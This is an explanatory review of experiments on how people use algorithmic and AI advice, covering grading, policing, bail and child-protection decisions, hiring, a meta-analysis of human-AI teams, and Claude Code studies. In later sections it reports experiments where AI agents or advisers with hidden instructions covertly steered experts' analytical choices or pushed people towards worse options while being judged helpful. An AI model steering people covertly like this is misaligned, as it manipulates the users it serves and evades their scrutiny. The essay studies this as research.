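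The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points off. In the harsh version, teachers were on average 1.38 points off when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 when it came from an algorithm, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics and county, the difference was 0.30 points (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The paper's headline result, that the error was 22% larger with the AI label, is based on this adjusted difference.

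In the lenient version, the averages were 1.93 for the colleague and 1.81 for the algorithm, and the difference was not significant. The confidence interval for the difference, −0.63 to 0.41, includes the effect found in the harsh version. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed the two versions together, they found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

The label's effect was small compared with the errors that remained in teachers' grades under either label. Although every answer was already marked, their grades were still off by between 1.4 and 1.9 points on average. The suggested grade probably kept them from correcting more, since their grades clustered around it. Some of the error may also come from their own grading habits, such as giving credit for effort. The experiment had no group that graded the exercise without a suggestion, which would have shown how much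 each contributed.

Goulas and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their result. They asked teachers to rate the source of the grade, and concluded that teachers let the harsh grade stand because they thought the algorithm more competent than a colleague. This is hard to reconcile with their report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though by less in the harsh one. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

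The label had no clear effect on Dutch citizens, made Dutch civil servants follow the score less, and made Greek teachers correct a harsh grade less. The answer format may explain part of the difference. A teacher slightly swayed by an algorithm can give a 7 instead of an 8, but a board member can only keep someone or let her go, so a small influence will rarely change the decision. These results don't support a general rule that people defer more to algorithms than to other people.

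### Police officers and advice that fits their experience

Selective adherence can also involve professional beliefs unrelated to ethnicity. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave Dutch police officers three written scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer chose one of two places to help seal off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place they would expect to be right. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so the expected choice was the place near the motorway. The system sometimes recommended the expected place and otherwise the other one, with or without a short explanation.

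The 124 officers completed 294 scenarios. They rated their trust in the expected recommendation at about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, with or without an explanation. Trust in the unexpected recommendation averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Officers trusted expected advice significantly more than unexpected advice, but explanations had no significant effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

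Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias and trust only advice that confirms what they already thought. This overstates the result, because trust in unexpected advice was still well above the middle of the scale. It is also doubtful that the pattern is a bias, since it can be reasonable to doubt surprising advice from an untried system. To tell sound experience from stubbornness, we would need to know where the suspects went, but the robbery was invented, so there is no correct answer to compare with the officers' judgements.

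The study originally included a group that received no recommendation, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because they could not use it to test their hypotheses. That group could have shown how often officers would have chosen the expected place without a recommendation, and so how much of their agreement with the system came from relying on it.

### Predicting what defendants will do

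Two older experiments with lay people do have this comparison with unadvised decisions, and they used real defendants whose later behaviour the researchers knew.

For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 American defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be rearrested. Some participants also saw predictions from a risk tool that the researchers had built. All participants earned more for more accurate estimates.

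| | Average accuracy score (1 is perfect) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The tool made its users more accurate, but not more accurate than the tool alone. Participants with the tool gained about 59% of the accuracy that they would have gained by copying it. They were unlikely to beat it, because the profiles they saw added only race and gender to the five facts that the tool used. A judge who has read the police account has information that the tool lacks, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether judges can improve on such a tool.

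The more confident participants were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the tool's accuracy had no significant relation to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw.

The paper's title refers to its finding that the tool's influence differed by defendants' race. Like the weight of advice, Green and Chen's measure of influence is how far estimates moved towards the tool's prediction, but it compares the average estimates of people with and without the tool. When the tool predicted a lower risk than unaided people did, its influence was about the same for black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When it predicted a higher risk, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, a relative difference of 25.9%.

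The difference in estimated risk is small. In those cases the tool raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. That gap was not significant when the researchers compared averages per defendant (p = 0.076), but it was when they treated each estimate as a separate observation.

Participants also went above the tool's prediction more often for black defendants (30%) than for white ones (22%). Here race itself had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the rest of the profile. Participants tended to go higher for people with more prior arrests and convictions, and black defendants had more of both on average. But the tool's prediction already reflected those records, so participants were counting them twice, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. Hiding a defendant's race would not prevent this double-counting.

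Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found that algorithmic advice had much less influence. In their first study, 103 Americans, most of whom reported having served on a jury, predicted whether each of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. After each answer they saw an algorithm's prediction, read that the algorithm was right 68% of the time, and answered again. They changed 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6%. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, far less than if they had always followed the advice.

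A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that participants could not tell good advice from bad. On balance, they deferred to the algorithm in about a fifth of disagreements, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions improved slightly only because the algorithm was right more often than they were.

The low influence may be partly due to the procedure. Participants could see their first answer while giving the second, which made it easy to repeat the first, and they could only answer yes or no. Green and Chen's participants saw the prediction from the start and could adjust their estimate in ten-point steps.

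Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to make people use the advice more. Paying participants to agree with the algorithm worked, but paying them for correct answers or telling them after every case whether the defendant had reoffended made no detectable difference. Each condition had only 20 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects of feedback or pay for accuracy. Still, the result raises the possibility that an office that rewards agreement with an algorithm will get it even if the advice is bad.

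All these participants predicted what defendants would do, but a judge has to decide what to do with them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) point out that better predictions don't guarantee better decisions if a risk score makes people care more about risk and less about other aims, such as a defendant's liberty. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS summarising their experiments on bail and lending, reports that participants who saw risk scores became more risk-averse. Someone using a score could therefore predict more accurately and still detain people whom they would otherwise have released at the same level of risk.

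### Can people correct a discriminatory algorithm?

The largest European experiment on this question comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public play applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of an invested sum to return to a lender, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. A third decided without advice, a third had advice from a "fair" algorithm that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" one that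 used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told those with an algorithm which kind they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic algorithm no less than the fair one. They followed neither closely. Even when the algorithm's grades for the applicants were two steps apart, they chose the one it preferred only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the algorithm. The advice still changed whom they chose. Professionals favoured women without advice, neither sex with the fair algorithm, and men with the generic one. The generic algorithm also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

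Gaudeul and colleagues had asked the professionals beforehand which applicants they preferred, which makes it possible to test for selective adherence. If people follow advice mainly when it suits them, those who prefer men should follow an algorithm that favours men, and those who prefer women should ignore it. Preferences would then affect choices more with that algorithm than without one, but they had about the same effect in all three groups. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair algorithm to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more when it shared them. The numbers fit a simpler description better, in which the algorithm shifted everyone's choices towards its recommendations by a similar amount and left their biases unchanged.

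On either reading, the professionals did not remove the algorithm's bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, which seems right for this task. But the professionals had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice, since only the applicant's performance affected their pay. A recruiter whose employer could face a discrimination claim has a reason to reject such advice, though it is uncertain whether that would be enough. In follow-up interviews and workshops, the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm.

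### From a short file to a full caseload

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend using lay people on the grounds that judges differ in experience and in their attitudes to bail, which would confound the comparison. I don't find this persuasive, because assigning the advice at random balances such differences among judges as well as among lay people. Cost and access are better reasons. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) argues more modestly that, although the participants are not experts and make no actual decisions, such studies can reveal general patterns in how people use advice, and lay people's accuracy can serve as a benchmark for experts.

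Which of these patterns hold in the workplace depends on how conditions there differ from those in the experiments. A hurried caseworker might rely on a score because checking it takes time. Goulas and colleagues note that time pressure, fatigue and ambiguous cases could make people rely more on an algorithm or more on their own judgement. Their experiment, in which the right grade was easy to work out, can't show which.

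Another difference is that the Dutch participants made one decision with a system they had never used. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people could become more deferential after long use of a reliable system, as pilots do with automation that rarely fails. A caseworker who has seen a tool get 200 cases right may stop checking and could miss an error in the next one. A survey with a single case can't detect this change.

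Survey participants also face no consequences for overriding the advice. An official may have to justify an override in writing, and may be blamed if the overridden warning turns out to be right. The override rate of almost 90% among Dutch citizens is therefore a poor guide to how often officials would override the score. The differences between randomly assigned groups are more informative, but they could also change when overriding has consequences. For example, officials might override an algorithm as readily as they would a consultant when nobody is watching, but less readily when a manager can see the algorithm's score on a dashboard.

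Future survey experiments could get closer to these conditions than the experiments above did. Researchers could put the written evaluation behind a link, set a time limit, and record who opens it. If people given an algorithm's score opened the evaluation less often than people given a consultant's score, that would be evidence of the failure to look that Skitka described.

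## Experiments with professionals and the pooled results

Green and Chen's participants predicted better with a risk tool than without it, but not as well as the tool alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether this pattern is typical by pooling experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their search found 5,126 papers, and they kept the 74 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

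### The average loss and the average gain

One experiment might count correctly labelled photographs while another measures the error in a sales forecast. To combine such results, Vaccaro and colleagues used *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores and makes a small correction for sample size:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2) - 9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

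Suppose people using an AI average 78% on a test, the AI alone averages 80%, and the standard deviation $s$ is 10 points. Then $g$ is about −0.2. With 20 people in each group ($n_1$ and $n_2$), the small-sample correction shrinks $g$ by only 2%.

People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), or about 6 points on this invented test. They scored 0.23 lower, or about 2 points, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The first figure may be too high, because small experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this problem in the second figure.

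| Comparisons included | *g* against the better of person and AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

In a decision task, such as setting bail, people choose from a fixed set of options. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Writing a report on a family is closer to a creation task. The gain in creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but it differs significantly from the loss in decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation involves much routine work that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person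 then chose between the two decisions.

### Fake reviews and birds

The last two rows of the table are the most surprising. One of the pooled experiments, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, shows both patterns. It used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When they had to classify photographs of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

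In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone's explanation is that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. The bird result supports this. Someone who followed good and bad advice equally often would have scored between 73% and 81%, so participants must have been able to tell good advice from bad.

People could get the fake-review result without being able to tell when the AI was right. If the errors of people and the AI were independent, then out of 100 reviews both would be right on 40, only the AI on 33, only the person on 15, and neither on 12. Someone who blindly followed the AI in 78% of the disagreements would get 69 right.

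But the reversal across all 106 experiments doesn't prove that people judge advice better when they are better at the task. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, both were right in 600, only the AI in 200 and only the person in 100. A person who accepts half of the right advice and a fifth of the wrong advice gets 780 cases right, 20 fewer than the AI alone. If we swap the 200 and the 100, making the person the better of the two, the same habits give 810, which is 10 more than the person alone. People who mostly keep their own answers score close to what they would get alone, so they can easily improve on that score but have trouble matching a better AI.

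### What the average hides

Differences between the experiments, rather than chance, account for 97.7% of the variation in their results. The average result of −0.23 is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen in any particular office.

Participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers. The type of participant made no significant difference, so there is no evidence here that professionals avoid the loss, but the professionals also did different tasks from the crowdworkers. About 85% of the comparisons came from decision tasks. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

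Most of the experiments scored overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in bail decisions a few rare errors can have extremely serious consequences, so a person who lowers average accuracy might still be worth involving if they prevent those errors.

The AI systems were also far weaker than those of 2026, and few were generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. That could be an early sign that people and AI work better together as AI improves. But better AI also means more tasks where the AI does better alone, and the losses were largest on those tasks.

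Newer evidence gives little support to the optimistic reading. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published *AutoAnalysis*, which uses AI agents to find experiments on generative AI, read them and extract the results. It covers 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the two (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The loss persists, but we can't say that it has grown since the first synthesis, because the 0.35 estimate comes from only 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 without the outliers.

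Some findings are more encouraging for professional work. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, and experiments that divided the task between person and AI did better against both baselines. AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, although the first synthesis had found no such effect. The researchers treat these patterns as exploratory, because experiments that divide up the work may also differ in their tasks or participants. They included only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review is slow, many of the models in the synthesis are probably a generation or more behind what professionals now use.

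### Consultants, data analysts and social scientists

The best-known experiment with professionals outside medicine is *Navigating the jagged technological frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. It appeared in *Organization Science* in 2026, but the researchers ran it in 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, an online review of such studies, GPT-4 improved the work of below-average performers by 43% and that of the others by 17%.

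Those gains came on tasks that suited the model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also chose a task to be beyond its abilities, and on that task consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between what a model can and can't do, and the consultants had to guess where it lay. A 2026 model might well get that task right, but it would still fail at others, and a consultant who has seen it succeed many times may be less ready for the failure.

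Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, saw a similar trade-off with an AI agent. They watched 20 professionals think aloud while taking a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, so they finished less of the test. The participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have both delegated more and made more mistakes.

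Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a much larger trial that measured output instead. Researchers at the company randomly assigned 400 social scientists to receive two months of access to Claude Code, its coding agent. After six months, these scientists had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so the lack of additional papers is hard to interpret. The scientists with access were also more likely than the control group to use AI for analysis (42% against 35%) and for robustness checks (39% against 28%), which repeat an analysis under different assumptions.

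Counting projects doesn't show who made the decisions in them. In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from June 2026, Anthropic describes people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. In a data analysis, though, deciding how to do the work includes making choices that can change the conclusion.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, released by Anthropic in October 2026) tested how far analysts leave such choices to an agent. The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a programme or treatment changed. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the study tested the assumption that experts who hand work to an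 agent still make the decisions that matter.

The participants analysed data from an invented farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service had raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted to see a gain of about 3% to 4%. Along the way they faced five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

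| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in levels | Difference-in-differences |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

Both options are defensible in every row. Weighting by production makes sense if the board cares about total output, and equal weights make sense if it cares about the typical member. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in the enrolled farms with the change in the others. That removes fixed differences between the farms, but it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

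For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received its assigned option in a hidden prompt. It had to argue for that option honestly, without altering the data, and change its recommendation if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know that the agent had been assigned an option.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The agent's side was drawn at random, so the analysts' own preferences would not have matched it 86% of the time.

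Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With 50 participants, though, the trial could have detected only large effects of these factors.

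The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it (p = 0.069), and 23 points more likely to recommend one that contradicted their own estimate if the agent favoured it (p = 0.110). Neither result is significant, but each person made only one recommendation, so the trial had much less data on this question than on the analytical decisions, and real effects of this size are quite possible.

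The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly. Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted each person's recommendation using only the sides that the coin had assigned on the four earlier decisions. They got 82% right, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The sample was so small that this is a difference of about ten people, and the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance. But the mechanism is plausible. The choice of measure and method moves the estimate above or below the board's threshold, and most analysts then recommend what the estimate implies. An analyst could therefore ignore the agent's view of the programme and still make the recommendation that its earlier advice had led to.

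When the researchers later asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick reports that no participant suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views, and that those who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

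Experts behaved like this before they had AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience anchored on those prices as heavily as students did, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. The 15% figure is weaker evidence of denial, because people who have to justify a statistical method normally discuss its merits rather than who suggested it, and because participants could recall most of their decisions accurately.

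### When neither option is wrong

None of the options open to Herdağdelen and colleagues' analysts was wrong, so their result wasn't overreliance. A reviewer looking for mistakes would have had no objection to their choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which people did over-rely on AI. In it, 233 people made everyday financial and emotional decisions. Each decision had one best option, and some of the AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse one. These advisers raised the odds that people preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight times, and most participants still called them helpful.

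The harm, if there is one, appears only across many analyses. Two ministries might each ask an analyst to evaluate the same programme. If the analysts had no agent and picked at random on the four decisions, they would agree on any one decision half of the time and on all four only 6% of the time. Matching results would then be good evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the method. If both analysts instead used agents that favour the same options, and each followed the agent 86% of the time, they would agree on any one decision 76% of the time and on all four 33% of the time. Matching results would then be weaker evidence than the ministries would think.

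Agents seem to share leanings. When Herdağdelen and colleagues did not tell Claude which side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In its survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, Anthropic raised the concern that an AI's distinctive analytical choices could "stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society.

The analysts were arguably sensible to defer on a toss-up, since there is little point in spending an hour choosing between two equally good methods, and the agent's arguments were honest. KIberblick reports that on 39% of the decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and that the agent stated its view first on 77% of them, often probably before the analyst had one. The agent may also have improved the work in other ways. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in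 method or code, against 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips provide no evidence about that comparison, since all 50 participants in the trial had the agent.

For the individual analyst, this reply is mostly right. It is less convincing when analysts gave up a position they had already stated. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is reasonable, but these analysts heard only one side, and a different coin flip would have given them an equally honest argument for the other. Contrary to the reply, a choice between equally good methods can also have consequences. If yield per hectare puts the service above the board's threshold and yield per unit of cost puts it below, the board needs to know that. Before signing an analysis, Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain how the conclusions might change under the alternatives.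 An analyst who can do that has little reason to worry about which method the agent preferred.

It is less certain how often agents have this much influence in ordinary work. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they told the agent to argue for one side, that they used a single task with synthetic data, and that the participants knew the methods but not the subject. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views about how to measure a farm's productivity. KIberblick adds that almost a third of the participants had at most two years' professional experience in analysis, and that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 had begun. The late registration matters little for an effect of 72 points, but the artificial setting matters more, because an agent that hadn't been told to take a side might present both options, or give way sooner when an analyst objects.

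The independence that analysts would lose by sharing an AI agent is also easy to overrate. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) revisits a project in which many research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. An earlier reanalysis had found that the researchers' own beliefs were a major reason their estimates differed. When the newer study gave two AI agents an anti-immigration belief in their instructions, the agents' estimates barely changed. Some of the variation among human analysts therefore comes from prejudice, which a shared agent might reduce. But if the agent's method favours one answer, every team that relies on it will lean the same way, and comparing their results won't reveal the bias.

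## Randomised trials in a bail court and in child protection

The analysts who deferred to Claude were studying invented farms, but a few American agencies have let researchers randomise algorithmic advice in real cases, where a decision could keep someone in jail or send an investigator to a family's home. In the Dane County bail court, the advice changed some decisions but did not measurably improve them. In two child protection agencies, children seem to have fared better when staff had a risk score.

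### What the printout changed in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment derives its three scores from the arrestee's age and eight facts about criminal history, such as current and past charges and earlier convictions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation in a random half of hearings. The official who decides is a court commissioner (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*), but later papers on the trial use the word "judge".

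The lawyers on both sides also received the printout, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report. The effect the trial measured therefore includes any protection from blame that the printout gave the judge and any change it made to the lawyers' arguments.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. They could work out the tool's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

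| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Without printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The judge agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it 43% of the time without the printout and 52% with it. When it recommended a signature bond, the judge granted one 85% of the time without the printout and 89% with it. These shifts almost cancelled out, so the judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, but the printout changed which defendants had to pay it.

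In the trial's first year, Greiner and colleagues also found that the type and amount of bail varied less when the judge had the printout. Treating similar arrestees more alike may be valuable even if the decisions are no more accurate.

### How the unknown part cancels

Nobody can measure the judge's error rate, but as the earlier example of 1,000 bail cases showed, random assignment still reveals how much the advice changes it. The general version of that argument uses shares instead of counts. Take new crime as the outcome, and call an arrestee "released" if the judge grants a signature bond. (This is a simplification, because some of these people stay in jail for other reasons, and some people with cash bail pay it and leave.)

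Let $a$ be the share of all arrestees who are released and commit a crime, and $c$ the share who are released and commit none. Both are in the records. Let $b$ be the share who get cash bail but would have committed no crime if released. This share is unknown. The error rate is $a + b$.

The sum $b + c$ is the share of arrestees who would commit no crime if released, $q$, which random assignment makes the same in both groups, apart from chance. With 1 for the group with the printout and 0 for the group without,

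$$b_1 + c_1 = q = b_0 + c_0, \quad \text{so} \quad b_1 - b_0 = c_0 - c_1.$$

The change in the unknown errors therefore equals the drop in the share of arrestees whom the judge releases and who commit no crime. Putting this into the difference between the two error rates gives

$$(a_1 + b_1) - (a_0 + b_0) = (a_1 - a_0) + (c_0 - c_1),$$

and the court records contain everything on the right. (Anyone checking the derivation should use Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint, because the journal version prints the cancelling step with a sign reversed, though its final formula is correct.) Someone who thinks that needless cash bail is only half as bad as a new crime can multiply the last bracket by a half.

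In Dane County the judge released nearly the same share of people in both groups, so the change in the error rate is about twice the change in $a$. If the printout leads the judge to release one person who will offend in place of one who won't, the swap adds two errors, a new crime and a needless bail. The printout could therefore help only if fewer of the people the judge released committed crimes.

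Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also found no sign that the printout made the judge better at overriding the tool's recommendations, either when it recommended cash bail or when it recommended a signature bond.

The paper describes these estimates as relatively precise, but the trial had little chance of detecting an improvement in this sample. If the printout only moved the judge towards its recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of decisions. Even if every change had been correct, the error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 percentage points. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the margin of error for new crime is about seven percentage points in either direction. The results are therefore good evidence that the printout did not cause a large harm,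 but they do little to rule out a modest benefit.

The comparison would also be misleading if defence lawyers told clients about their scores and this changed how the clients behaved. Any such effect was probably small, since the final report found almost the same rate of new crime in both groups. The judge may also have carried habits from cases with the printout to cases without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, a 2025 paper, uses the trial's records to simulate how design choices change the estimated effect on judges.

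### The tool without the judge

No group in the trial had its bail set by the tool alone. Researchers can still compare the tool with the unaided judge by looking only at cases where the two disagree, because when they agree they are either both right or both wrong.

In 195 cases without the printout, the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended cash bail, so the records show whether that person then committed a crime. Suppose that 60 of them did (the number is invented). The judge was then wrong in 60 cases and the tool in the other 135, so the tool made 75 more errors. In another 89 cases, the judge set cash bail and the tool recommended release, so the records can't show whether the person would have committed a crime if released without cash bail. If none of the 89 would have, the judge was wrong in all of these cases, and the tool made 14 fewer errors than the judge overall.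 If all of them would have, the tool was wrong in all 89 and made 164 more errors overall.

Randomisation narrows the range of possible answers but can't settle the question. The people the tool would release are a similar mix in both groups, and the judge set cash bail for fewer of them when the printout was available (70 instead of 89). Researchers can therefore use the group with the printout to fill in some of the missing outcomes. The range is narrowest when the judge and the tool mostly agree.

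Comparing only needless cash bail can give a clearer answer. In the example, the tool sets needless cash bail for 135 people whom the judge released, while the judge sets it for at most 89 people whom the tool would have released. The tool is therefore harsher whatever the missing outcomes are. In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the tool alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge, with no clear reduction in crimes or missed court dates by people it released.

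Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on how much weight needless bail gets. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if one needless bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as one missed date. The threshold was 1.78 for new crime and 0.35 for violent crime. The tool was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

The result for violent crime is weaker evidence against the tool than it looks. Only 5% of arrestees committed a new violent crime, but the tool recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, so most of those recommendations had to count as errors. Releasing everyone would probably have scored better on this measure than either the tool or the judge. The tool's result reflects the strictness of the county's formula as well as any weakness in the scores. Angelova and colleagues' method of matching release rates would separate the two.

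The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Like the tool, Llama 3 was harsher than the judge. Testing a stronger model that also read the police officer's account would be more interesting.

Finally, they looked for cases in which the judge should see the recommendation. Their best simple rule showed it only for arrestees with the violence flag and fairly high risk scores for missing court and committing a new crime. Compared with never showing it, this rule lowered the error rate by only one percentage point.

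### When bail changes little

Danser and colleagues found the same pattern in the final report, which covers the whole trial. Among arrestees with a score of 5 for new crime, the judge granted signature bonds to 45% with the printout and 58% without it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But among all arrestees, 28% committed a new crime in the group with the printout and 27% in the group without it. Missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

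Danser and colleagues think there were probably two reasons: the scores did not separate risky arrestees from safe ones very well, and bail did little to change anyone's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not with low cash bail. If so, even perfect advice could have reduced new crime by at most about five percentage points, and the actual limit was lower because the judge already set bail for some of these people.

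Weak deterrence can explain why crime did not fall, but not why the judge's error rate stayed the same. That rate compares each decision with what the arrestee would do if released, whether or not bail would have prevented it. A judge who became better at identifying future offenders would therefore make fewer errors even if bail deterred nobody. The lack of improvement suggests weak scores or poor use of them more than weak deterrence, though the estimate has the wide margin of error described above.

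Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, make the distinction between risk and benefit explicit. They sort defendants into those who would not offend under either decision, those whom cash bail would keep from offending, those whom it would cause to offend, and those who would offend either way. Setting bail prevents a crime only if it deters the defendant, and a high risk score can't be used to tell such defendants from those who would offend regardless.

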